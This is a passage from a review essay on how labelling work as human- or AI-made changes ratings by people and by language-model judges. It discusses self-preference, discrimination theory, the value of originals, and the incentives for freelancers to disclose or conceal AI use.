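A crossed design gives better evidence on more recent models. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took answers that professionals and GPT-4o gave to health questions, and labelled each answer as human-authored or AI-generated. Forty people gave the answers an average trust score of 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored the same answers higher under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

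Whatever the label, both people and models gave GPT-4o's answers higher scores than the professionals' answers.

Sun and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weight that a model's calculations give to each part of its input. In the open models they examined, attention per word fragment was higher for the label than for the answer, and the difference was greater with the human label. But a meaningless placeholder label received the most attention, so attention to a label does not measure how much the label raises trust.

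### Flawed arguments

*Label Over Logic?*, from May 2026, seems to show the opposite of Haverals and Martin's result, with people more swayed by labels than models. Participants each rated the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as presenting two options as the only ones. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments. The last two columns average the three models' scores:

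| Stated author | People, flawed comments | People, sound comments | Models, flawed comments | Models, sound comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 3.38 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 2.36 | 3.18 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 2.49 | 3.39 |

People gave flawed comments about the same low score with an AI label as with no label, but nearly a point more with a human label. This suggests that the human label raised scores and the AI label didn't lower them. A label for a human with AI assistance, which participants took to mean human ideas polished by AI, raised scores just as much. People who saw either of these two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have checked the arguments less carefully.

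All three models scored both kinds of comment higher under the human label than under the AI label, and the overall effect of the label was significant. No difference between two labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the paper describes the models as largely stable across labels. For sound comments the average gap was 0.27 points, while people showed no such gap. The models scored unlabelled sound comments about the same as human-labelled ones, so the AI label seems to have lowered scores more than the human label raised them. The label affected people far more when the argument was bad, and perhaps affected the models slightly more when it was good.

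### Digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite preference. A *digital twin* is a model set up to answer as a particular person would. Here, each twin was GPT-4.1 supplied with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In one of the paper's 19 studies, 1,174 people and their twins rated the creativity of ideas for healthy-living apps on a five-point scale. Each rated 20 ideas, either all from people or all from twins. As in Zhang and Gosline's experiment, raters were blind, partly informed or fully informed about the source.

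When raters weren't told whether ideas came from people or AI twins, people rated the twins' ideas higher than human ideas (3.32 versus 3.20), while the twins rated human ideas higher than twins' ideas (3.31 versus 3.21). Telling the twins that ideas were human lowered their ratings of those ideas by 0.054 points, an effect Peng and colleagues call "human aversion".

The evidence for this aversion is very weak. The fall was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and the paper's regression implies that learning the source also lowered the twins' ratings of AI ideas by 0.03 points, so the falls for human and AI ideas differed by only about 0.02 points. The twins' ratings of human ideas fell more clearly in the partly informed group, by 0.066 points, but those twins did not know that the ideas were human. The twins were also poor substitutes for people, since their average ratings barely correlated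 with people's average ratings of the same ideas (r ≈ 0.1).

### Why the results disagree

Differences between model generations can't fully explain why the results differ. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested both in the study of flawed arguments and in Sun and colleagues' study, which found a label effect. More plausibly, the results differ because the studies measured different things. The author's identity can be some evidence of whether health advice is trustworthy, but not of whether an argument is valid. However, the models' leniency towards nine forbidden letters shows that a clear rule does not always prevent a label effect.

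As with people, a label's effect on a model probably looks much larger when the model chooses between two texts than when it rates one. Suppose a human label adds 0.2 points to a model's rating of a passage, and the model always chooses the passage with the higher score. Swapping the labels will then reverse its choice for every pair whose unlabelled scores are less than 0.2 points apart. If a third of the pairs are that close, the model will choose a passage 33 percentage points more often when that passage has the human label than when the other one does.

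The studies also used different prompts. The prompt for flawed arguments directed the models' attention to the logic, Cheong and colleagues included an author's photograph and biography, and the digital twins were told to answer as a particular human. A twin's response to the word "AI" may therefore partly reflect the views the model attributes to that person. The prompt probably doesn't explain all of the stability in the study of flawed arguments, because asking the models to reason step by step or to act as experts made little difference.

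Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn the preference in training, from text that criticises AI work and from human feedback that rewards agreement with people. None of these experiments tested this explanation. Future experiments could test it by comparing versions of the same model before and after training on human feedback.

### A model's preference for its own style

A model can also favour its own writing when the text has no author label. This *self-preference* is separate from any label effect. To measure it, researchers need blind ratings from several models, because a model that rates its own text highest may have written the best text.

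Suppose model A gives its own text 6 and model B's text 5, while B gives both texts 5.5. If neither model favoured its own text, the gap between the two ratings should be the same for both models, even if one is a stricter rater. Instead, the gap is 1 point for A and zero for B. If the models' tastes are otherwise the same, this 1-point difference is the sum of their self-preferences.

The blind results above don't provide clear evidence of self-preference. The models in Sun and colleagues' study scored GPT-4o's health answers higher than the professionals', but so did people, so the answers may just have been better. When the passages were unlabeled, Haverals and Martin's 13 models chose GPT-4's about half the time, and the digital twins preferred human ideas.

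Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two effects by removing writing style. Ten models rated sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so none of the wording was their own. In blind ratings, self-preference disappeared, and models rated their own selections slightly lower than others' even after adjustment for selection quality and rater strictness. When Chae and colleagues added labels, the models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whichever model had made them. This suggests that style may cause some of the self-preference found in ordinary text, and that labels can produce favouritism even without differences in style.

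Models respond differently to labels that name a rival AI as the author. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put different authors' names on the same texts and found that Claude rated them higher under rival AI models' names, by 0.279 on average, while Gemini rated them lower, by 0.175. The effect also varied by document, and Claude's preference for rival names rose to 0.77 for a text about chess. Hiding the author's name would remove this bias, but a model could still recognise and favour its own style.

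## Is a lower rating for AI-credited work a mistake?

A lower rating for work credited to AI can be reasonable or mistaken, depending on the reason for it. An editor who cannot check every fact in an article may reasonably treat its authorship as evidence of its accuracy. A reader may care that a person wrote a poem, just as a collector cares who painted a picture. But a viewer who rates a picture as less bright because of its label has misjudged something they can see. Most experiments cannot distinguish these three reasons because each can produce the same lower score.

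### The author as evidence of hidden quality

An evaluator who cannot fully inspect a work can combine what they see with what they expect from that kind of author:

rating = w × observed quality + (1 − w) × expected quality.

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who cannot inspect the work at all, to 1, for someone who can see everything that matters. Suppose w is 0.7, and the evaluator expects work by people to merit 6 out of 7 and work by AI to merit 5. A work that looks like a 5.5 then gets 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.65 under a human label and 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.35 under an AI label. The gap is 0.3 regardless of how good the work looks, because it equals (1 − w) times the difference in expectations.

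The economist Edmund Phelps proposed this model in 1972 for employers judging job applicants (Onuchic, 2022, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*). In his version, w = V / (V + N), where V is the variance of true quality within the group and N is the variance of the error in the evaluator's inspection. If V is 1 and N is 0.43, w is 0.7. Averaging four independent inspections divides N by four, which raises w to 0.9 and cuts the gap to 0.1. The gap also shrinks, to 0.06 at w = 0.7, if the evaluator learns that AI work averages 5.8. If AI work averages more than 6, the AI label should raise the rating.

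This explanation does not fit the penalty on short stories very well. Someone who has just finished a very short story has seen nearly everything in it, so when asked how much they enjoyed it, they have hardly any hidden quality left to estimate. A 6% fall from a rating of 5 is 0.3 points, as in the example. If w is 0.9, readers would have to expect AI stories to be three points worse than human ones to produce that gap, but the most and least popular of Raj and colleagues' prize-winning stories were only 2.6 points apart.

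Readers use what they believe about a text's author to predict what they have not yet read. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) interrupted a story about a professor struggling to finish a novel and asked readers what would happen next. Those who believed ChatGPT had written the story were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his own writing.

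The author can also affect how much a good first impression is worth. Keenan and colleagues argue that clear, polished writing is normally a sign of valuable research, because researchers have less reason to take that much trouble over weak findings. AI makes polish cheap, so it becomes weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator expects 5.5 from both people and AI, but uses a weight of 0.7 for people and 0.5 for AI:

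| How good the work looks | Rating under a human label | Rating under an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.55 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 4.45 | 4.75 |

The AI label lowers the rating of work that looks good and raises the rating of work that looks bad. Over a balanced set of works the two effects cancel out, so an average penalty must have another cause, such as lower expectations of AI. But an editor who buys only work rated above 6.4 would still take the best human work and reject AI work that looks equally good. If expectations of AI are also a little lower, the label mainly affects work that looks good. That might explain why *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* found a penalty only for highly useful products, though the study linked the penalty to people feeling threatened.

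### Statistical and taste-based discrimination

Economists who study hiring make a similar distinction. *Statistical discrimination* means using what one knows about a group to estimate an individual's unseen productivity. *Taste-based discrimination* means treating equally productive people differently because of a preference about their group. Using an AI label as evidence of quality resembles the first, and preferring human work for its own sake resembles the second.

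Employers can also have false beliefs about a group. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019, a different team from the one that studied suspicion of AI in creative texts) show that researchers can easily mistake these beliefs for a preference. Of the economics papers on discrimination they reviewed from 1990 to 2018, 62% discussed the difference between taste-based and statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

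In their experiment, employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave each worker's country, gender and age, but not their score. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When the researchers asked employers to predict the scores, they wrongly expected Americans to do much worse. Without these predictions, the usual analysis would have led researchers to conclude that employers disliked Americans. Employers then saw the true average scores and made offers to ten more workers, and these offers shifted in the direction that corrected the mistake.

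A label effect on AI work could have the same cause. Readers who mostly see careless AI text may have expectations that fit what they usually read but not the texts in an experiment, which researchers have often selected or edited. In the experiments with short stories and poems, readers preferred the AI work when AI and human work had no labels or the same label. Someone with accurate expectations about those texts would have rated them higher on learning that an AI wrote them.

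The analogy with hiring has limits. In the standard models, an employer gains the same from equally productive workers whatever their group, whereas human origin may be part of what a buyer of art wants. Economists also expect competition from more profitable, unprejudiced rivals to drive out prejudiced employers, but a gallery that refuses AI pictures may lose nothing if its customers share its taste. The moral objection is different too, because people usually choose whether to use AI, unlike their race, and that choice affects how they make the work.

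An employer also eventually learns how productive a new hire is, but there may be no comparable fact about how good a poem is. If two readers still disagree about a poem after ten readings, more evidence about its author will not show which of them is right.

### Originals and forgeries

Philosophers have long argued about whether it is reasonable to value a work for its origin. Their standard example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who sold forged Vermeers. In 1937 an authority on Dutch painting praised one of them as Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when he was accused of selling a national treasure to the enemy because one of his forgeries had reached Hermann Göring. The painting praised in 1937 looked the same after the confession, so it is not obvious why anyone should have admired it less.

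Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler argued that learning a work is a forgery gives people no aesthetic reason to rate it lower. The philosopher Gregory Currie took a similar position on copies, though he set aside forgery and deception. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* summarises his position as the claim that a copy and an original differ aesthetically only if people can perceive a difference between them. If the same is true of AI labels, any fall in aesthetic rating caused by a label is a mistake, because the label changes nothing that people can perceive in the work.

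Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, replies that a work of art is also something a person has achieved. He imagines a listener, Smith, who is dazzled by how fast a pianist plays Liszt on a recording, but loses his enthusiasm when a friend explains that engineers sped it up. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring what he believed was the pianist's own speed. On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement.

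Dutton also gives a guide to which judgements may change. He borrows an example from John Dewey, in which people learn that an object they took for a primitive artefact is a natural accident. They can still call it angular, jagged or perhaps even graceful, but they can no longer call it economical or witty, because those two words credit somebody with doing something. They can still enjoy the object without admiring it in the same way.

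Dutton's argument supports lower ratings for the skill behind an AI picture, but it does not show that AI work deserves a low rating overall. An honestly labelled AI picture misrepresents nothing. Dutton also expects standards to change with technology, and thinks Smith might come to admire the engineer's skill once he understands it. People who learn how someone made a picture with AI might find a different achievement to admire, or they might find very little to admire.

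Kulka (2025), in *Umělecká hodnota a argument o originalitě*, distinguishes a work's aesthetic value from its artistic value and argues that both are essential to judging art. Two identical pictures could then be equally beautiful while only one was an important original work.

Psychologists have found that ordinary people value origin in this way. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which people read about an original object and an exact duplicate. Their results suggest that people prefer the original because it is the product of a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it. The belief that touch passes something from the artist to the object may be magical thinking, but *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that this does not by itself make the resulting judgements about art wrong.

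Physical contact is a weak reason for preferring human writing, because a poet has never touched the reader's copy of a poem. The value people place on contact also varies between cultures. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Americans valued a celebrity's own sweater at 78.5 on average and an identical duplicate at 28.6. Indian respondents valued them at 59.9 and 49.1, but the difference was not reliable. Both groups valued a real moon rock far above a perfect copy, so people can prefer an original even when no artist was involved.

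A better reason for wanting a human poet is that a poem can be a message from someone. Bianchi and colleagues describe the view that a work is valuable partly because it conveys emotions its creator felt, which a work by an AI that feels nothing could not do. They also point out that people enjoy a patterned fabric or a well-designed chair without thinking about anyone's feelings. So whether the lack of a sender matters depends on what someone wants from the work, and it matters more for a condolence letter than for a wallpaper design.

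None of these arguments can justify a lower score for readability, brightness or correctness. A reader can reasonably be less moved by a sentence because nobody meant it, but that doesn't make the sentence harder to read.

### When is a label effect a bias?

Whether a label effect is a bias depends on what the rating was supposed to measure:

- If evaluators could check the quality for themselves and the label changed their answer, the effect is a bias.
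- If the quality was hidden, it is a bias only if the gap differs from what accurate expectations and a sensible weight would produce.
- If the question was how much they value the work, a preference for human origin is a legitimate answer. Someone who objects to that preference needs a moral argument, because an experiment cannot show it to be mistaken.

By this test, several of the lower ratings are mistakes. Horton and colleagues found that viewers rated the same images as less bright and less colourful when they believed an AI had made them. The viewers may have seen no difference and simply answered with their general opinion of the images, as people often do when asked a specific question, but the lower ratings were wrong either way. In a study by Keenan and colleagues, readers made the same kind of error without an AI label when they marked down GPT-4's posts for their layout, which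 was identical to the layout of the human posts.

Other results are harder to classify. For example, Haverals and Martin's evaluators made opposite judgements of identical features. On Dutton's account, such a reversal can be reasonable for wit, which requires somebody to be witty, but not for whether a passage avoids the letter "e".

Experiments with false labels also cause errors that are not the evaluator's fault. Someone who has correctly learned that AI health advice is less reliable on some topic will underrate a doctor's answer when a researcher credits it to AI. The rating is wrong, but trusting AI less on that topic may work well outside the experiment. To call that a bias, researchers need to know how AI and human work compare in the places people normally encounter them.

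### Four cases

Readers can see nearly everything in a short poem, so knowing who wrote it is little help in judging whether it scans or makes sense. They may reasonably find it less meaningful as a message, or less impressive as an achievement, if an AI wrote it. Whether the poem will reward rereading is partly hidden, and readers could use the author to predict that, but only if they had reread enough AI poems to know. Readers asked to rate "quality" could be judging any of these things, so it is hard to call a lower score either right or wrong.

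**A business idea.** Nobody can see whether an idea will make money, so its source is potentially useful evidence, and few investors want human ideas for their own sake. But the evidence does not clearly favour people. In Boussioux and colleagues' contest, blind evaluators rated AI ideas 0.17 points higher for value and 0.11 points lower for novelty. If those were the true differences, an evaluator with w = 0.7 should raise an AI idea's rating for value by 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05 points and lower its rating for novelty by about 0.03. Both adjustments are too small to notice, so a large penalty would be a mistake. The experiment with start-up ideas, in which the label made almost no difference, came close to the right answer. (Blind ratings are still only opinions, and actual profits might show a bigger difference.)

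Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so a reviewer may still worry that a code change that passes them is insecure or will be hard to maintain. The label doesn't change the test results, but if AI code really does worse on security or maintenance, the reviewer can fairly count AI authorship as evidence against the change. A reviewer who reads the code carefully should rely less on who wrote it.

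The engineers at the Chinese company lowered their opinion of the author's competence, which is a separate judgement from the quality of the code. If they did this because AI help makes good code weaker evidence of skill, the penalty should be larger for excellent code than for mediocre code, because the author can be credited less for the excellence. The experiment could not test this because all the engineers saw the same code. This reasoning also doesn't justify penalising women more than men for the same AI use, unless using AI is stronger evidence of low skill in women.

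Someone also has to take responsibility for the code when it fails. A team can reasonably reject a change if no engineer will do so, but that is no reason to call the code itself bad.

A computer program has checked every step of a machine-checked proof, so the proof is correct regardless of who or what wrote it. In the formula, w is 1, and any effect of the label on ratings of correctness is an error. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, but they can do this by reading the statement, which is the same under either label.

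Mathematicians may also want a proof to help them understand why the theorem is true, and they can judge that by reading it too. The label matters for credit and for assessing the person who submitted the proof. Someone whose AI found the whole argument has shown less skill at proving theorems than someone who found it alone, and a hiring committee may take that into account without doubting the theorem.

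### Data that would separate the reasons

Researchers could separate the three reasons by changing what evaluators know and what they gain from being right. The table gives the likely effect on the gap between human and AI labels:

| Change | If evaluators use the author as evidence | If they value human origin | If they misjudge what is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay them for predicting a blind panel's average rating | Remains while they think the label is informative | Disappears from their predictions | Shrinks if they look more carefully |
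| Tell them the work's true quality after each of many ratings | Moves to the real average difference | Remains in what they will pay | Shrinks if they notice their errors |
| Give them 20 independent blind reviews of the work | Almost disappears | Remains in what they will pay | May remain in their own ratings |

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues recommend giving evaluators more information of the same type, such as more reviews, because this reduces the effect of expectations but not of preferences. In the earlier example, the gap should shrink from 0.3 to about 0.02 when an evaluator has 20 equally informative reviews in addition to their own inspection. If a gap of 0.2 remained, most of it would have to come from something other than expectations. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues also recommend asking evaluators directly what they expect from each group, which few experiments on AI labels do.

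Rather than paying readers for accuracy, Abel and Johnson asked them to spend their own money, from a 50-cent bonus, to read the rest of a story. The price was random, so readers gained nothing by misstating what the rest was worth to them. Readers who believed ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but their average offer was only 0.2 cents lower. A fall in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations is unlikely. This suggests that the lower ratings did not arise because readers expected to enjoy the rest less or had a strong private preference for a human author.

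Some readers may have used the rating scales to express a general objection to AI rather than to judge the story. Those who said they would pay more for human writing rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was labelled as AI-written, while the others rated it about the same under both labels. Of the people who preferred human writing, 64% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason. Concern for livelihoods cannot make a story more predictable, yet predictability was one of the ratings on which the two groups differed most. However, Abel and Johnson asked about the preference after the ratings, so some readers may have disliked the story first and explained it afterwards.

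*Valuing AI Art* (2024), an experiment plan, proposes laboratory auctions of human and AI images that people cannot tell apart. Bidders could offer more for the human images either because they prefer human origin or because they believe human art will be easier to resell. Asking them what they think others would pay would help separate the two reasons.

Repeated feedback works only if evaluators receive it for work they would normally avoid. Onuchic describes a model in which buyers avoid sellers from one group, so little information about those sellers accumulates. Even a good rating then becomes weaker evidence of a seller's quality, which gives buyers more reason to stay away. Similarly, an editor who never reads AI-labelled submissions cannot learn how good they are. Experimenters should therefore assign work at random and tell evaluators how good it was, whether or not they would have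 chosen it.

Verifiable outcomes, such as bugs found within a year or the profits of a funded idea, would show whether evaluators give too much weight to who made the work. If AI-credited code has fewer bugs than human-credited code with the same rating, reviewers have probably marked it down too heavily. The outcomes alone would not show why, since either a false belief about AI or a dislike of it could cause this.

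It would help to have evaluators rate the work and its maker separately, as in the 2024 experiment on news, travel, health and jokes. Researchers should also ask evaluators how much it matters to them that a person made the work, and Chen and colleagues recommend measuring such opinions before people see the work. In a simple experiment, researchers could let a random half of evaluators record their objections to AI before rating the work. If the AI label lowers ratings of clarity or correctness less in that half, some of the usual penalty comes from people who had no other way to express their objection.

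## What do workers, buyers and regulators do when disclosing AI is costly?

People who disclose that they used AI usually get lower ratings or lose trust. Concealing it often avoids this penalty, because most evaluators can't tell when AI was used. Honest users are therefore worse off than concealers, unless concealers are likely to be caught and lose a lot when they are.

Suppose a client pays a freelancer $100 for a report, and AI would save the freelancer $20 worth of time. Disclosing AI use would cost the freelancer $10 in future work, because the client would think a little less of them. Getting caught after concealing it would cost $60. If q is the chance of getting caught, the choices are worth:

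| Choice | Value | If q = 5% | If q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | 100 − 20 | $80 | $80 |
| Use AI and disclose it | 100 − 10 | $90 | $90 |
| Use AI and conceal it | 100 − 60q | $97 | $76 |

If disclosing AI use brings a loss of 10 and getting caught concealing it brings a loss of 60, concealment has the lower expected loss when q, the chance of getting caught, is below 10/60, or about 17%. In general, that threshold is the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from getting caught.

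If disclosure cost $30 instead of $10, an honest worker would be left with $70 using AI but $80 working without it. A worker who concealed AI use would still expect $97, with a 5% risk of being caught. A large disclosure penalty can therefore lead honest workers to give up a useful tool without changing what concealers expect to earn.

### Using less AI when a manager can see it

Some workers can't conceal their AI use because software records it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested what they do instead by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise 50 blurred pictures each. For each picture, they chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI system's recommendation. If it differed from their choice, they could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none of them did better alone.

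The job paid $10, and the best workers had a chance to repeat it for $20. A human resources (HR) specialist would score the workers to help decide who came back. For a random third of them, the specialist would see only how many pictures they got right in the end. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate in the same task with the same AI help.

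| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all pictures) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Making workers' use of AI visible led them to ignore good advice from it. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but that choice was not reliably more accurate, and they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog calculated that accuracy would have fallen by about as much if 14% of the hidden-use group's switches to the AI's answer had been cancelled at random.

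Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also read a reassurance that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but they cut their AI use as much as the other half did. Some said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by relying less on AI.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one trait to highlight in public feedback on their profiles. In the hidden group, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use. Almog concludes that workers worry about seeming unsure of themselves. But those workers had also read that heavy AI use might concern future employers, which may have prompted some of the worry.

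Workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from one another. Almog rehired some of them and asked those from the visible groups to score 20 other workers from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and AI use. Evaluators were paid for every picture that a partner later got right, and the higher they scored a worker, the more likely that worker was to become their partner. Scores rose by about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and fell by 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

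That penalty would make sense only if heavier AI users did worse in the second job than equally accurate workers who used AI less. This seems unlikely, since the heavier users would have the same AI in that job.

Even so, the workers cut back on AI too much by these evaluators' standards. Using AI 4.3 percentage points less would have raised their scores by 0.36 × 4.3 ≈ 1.5 points, but the resulting loss of accuracy would have lowered their scores by about 2.7 points. The HR specialist may have weighed AI use and accuracy differently.

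### Saying nothing unless the client asks

Most freelancers have more choice about what clients learn. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 of them for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*. The most common approach, taken by 16, was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Nine disclosed it with a reassurance, for example that they had made the final decisions themselves, eight decided case by case, five disclosed it openly from the start, and three would not disclose it at all.

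In surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients, 25.9% of the clients expected freelancers to disclose their use of AI without being asked, but only 8.6% of the freelancers said they would.

Most of these freelancers said that they were not hiding anything out of fear, and that announcing AI use felt as odd as telling a boss which email program they used. Nearly two-thirds thought clients could usually recognise AI work, and some took a client's silence as consent. These reasons mostly differ from the one in the payoff example, where people stay quiet because they are unlikely to get caught. The freelancers thought discovery was likely (a high q) but would do them little harm, because few clients strongly opposed AI.

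The clients were much less sure that they could recognise AI work, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5. Many of them probably don't know that their freelancers use AI, although the freelancers assume they do. Some freelancers may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they deceive clients. Several said that they would fall behind competitors if they gave up AI.

Hwang and colleagues then showed 100 freelancers the AI policies that clients had written. Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use when a policy encouraged it. When a policy banned AI, clients expected freelancers to report any breach, but freelancers often reasoned that doing so would only confirm their misconduct. Clients who object most to AI use are therefore the least likely to be told about it, as the payoff example predicts when workers lose a lot by disclosing.

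When workers don't disclose that they used AI, the people who receive their work may not know what needs checking. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work from others. They estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that recipients need information that counts against the senders who give it.

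### Does crediting AI make other people try less?

Disclosure may also affect how much effort colleagues put into a shared project. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone in a country saw the same slogans, randomly credited to a marketing professional or AI-powered marketing software. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task, from 1 to 7, before and after doing it. At the end, they could suggest their own slogan.

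Meaning fell by about 0.09 points more under the AI label than under the human one (d ≈ 0.07), a difference too small to detect in either country alone. The AI label also lowered the share of people who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points, which is about 13% of the overall share of 25.9%.

The evidence on effort comes mainly from the Netherlands, where the fall was 4.4 percentage points. In the United States the fall was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way, so the true effect there could be zero or as large as the Dutch one.

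Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people see less point in contributing when a machine has already done the creative part. But loss of meaning does not explain the pattern very well, because the Americans' effort hardly changed even though their sense of meaning fell at least as much as the Dutch participants' did. The study also had no unlabelled group, so it may be that the professional inspired people, not that the AI discouraged them.

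Abel and Johnson's story experiment found the opposite. Participants who had seen the AI label transcribed about 19% more words in a later one-minute task. But only people who had chosen to work in exchange for the story's ending did that task, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Nikolova and colleagues gave everyone the chance to contribute, which makes their comparison less prone to this problem, although contributing an optional slogan at the end of a survey is very different from ordinary teamwork.

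### Suspicious readers

Amazon's shoppers rarely see an AI label on a book, so some readers make the accusation themselves. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 bestsellers in eight categories. An AI model identified 38 of them, or 4.4%, as accusing the book of being AI-written. (Two of the 38 turned out to make no such claim.)

The accusations were concentrated in reviews of books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%) contained one, all about the same three titles. Gardening books came next, at 5.7%. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Others had little, and 7 of the 36 genuine accusations included no evidence.

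Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt sales. Accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The most accused book still averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews.

However, this sample could hardly have shown that such accusations hurt sales, because every book in it was a bestseller when Dibia collected the reviews. A book that lost most of its buyers after being accused would not have been on the list. Popular books also attract more reviews, which gives them more chances to be accused.

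### What people say they would pay, and what they pay

Buyers state a stronger preference for human work than they have shown with real money. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Millet and colleagues (2023) in which 800 British participants were less willing to buy an art poster if it was credited to AI, but the purchase was hypothetical. In Abel and Johnson's study, readers offered almost the same amount of real money to finish a story whether it was labeled as written by AI or by a human.

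The products may explain some of this difference. A human artist may be part of a poster's appeal but matter less to someone who wants to finish a story. An experiment could separate the explanations by asking some people what they would pay for a poster and having others actually pay for the same one.

AI writing can sell when nobody labels it. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran AI detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with a substantial amount of detected AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from books with none. None of the books with detected AI text disclosed AI use, so they avoided any disclosure penalty, and we can't tell from their sales how many copies they would have sold with a label.

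### Certifying human work

If buyers do value human authorship, human authors could try to prove it with a certificate. Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a novel they knew a person had written and $8 for one they knew was by AI. If they think AI wrote 20% of unlabelled novels, an unlabelled novel is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = $9.60,

and a trusted certificate adds 40 cents. If they think AI wrote half of them, the unlabelled price falls to $9 and the certificate adds $1. A certificate would thus become more valuable as AI books spread, even if buyers' tastes stayed the same.

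The certificate would also become more tempting to fake. In the second case, an author who used AI could gain $1 a copy by falsely claiming it, and if everyone did so, buyers would learn nothing from it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) draws on a distinction from signalling theory between signals that depend on social enforcement and signals that cost too much to fake. A plain "human-made" claim is the first kind, so it is credible only if someone investigates and punishes false claims, and the expected cost of cheating is more than the $1 gained.

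The certifier also has to decide how much AI help is too much. In LeeYouk's interviews with two creators and four social media viewers, the idea of crediting work as human-made raised concerns about vague categories and strategic claims. A novelist who used AI to correct spelling and one who used it to plan the plot might both call their books human-written.

There is little evidence yet that claiming not to have used AI brings any reward. In Carnevale's experiment with an advertising employee, saying that no AI was involved did not improve the employee's reputation. But the employee made that claim, and buyers might respond differently to a certificate from an independent body.

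### Wrongful suspicion

People who used no AI can still be penalized if others suspect them of hiding its use. Two of the books in Dibia's sample came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, yet reviewers in 2024 and 2025 said they were AI-generated or copied from ChatGPT. Dibia thinks "AI-generated" is becoming a general complaint about formulaic writing. That is especially unfair to people who write exam guides and other books that have to follow a set structure.

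Label experiments give a rough idea of how much a false accusation of AI use can hurt an author's work. Raj and colleagues in effect made such an accusation when they credited prize-winning human stories to an AI, and the stories' appeal fell by about 7%. An actual accusation could do more harm because it also implies that the author lied. A wrongly accused author looks just like one whose AI use has been exposed, and in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, exposure reduced trust more than admission did.

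Clients who accuse carelessly also do little to discourage concealment. In the payoff example, suppose clients catch 40% of concealers but also wrongly accuse 30% of freelancers who used no AI, and each accusation costs the freelancer $60. A freelancer who used no AI then expects 80 − 0.3 × 60 = $62, while a concealer expects 100 − 0.4 × 60 = $76. If there were no false accusations, the freelancer who used no AI would get $80 and do better than the concealer. If clients only guess, they accuse both groups equally often and the concealer keeps the full $20 advantage.

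### What European law requires

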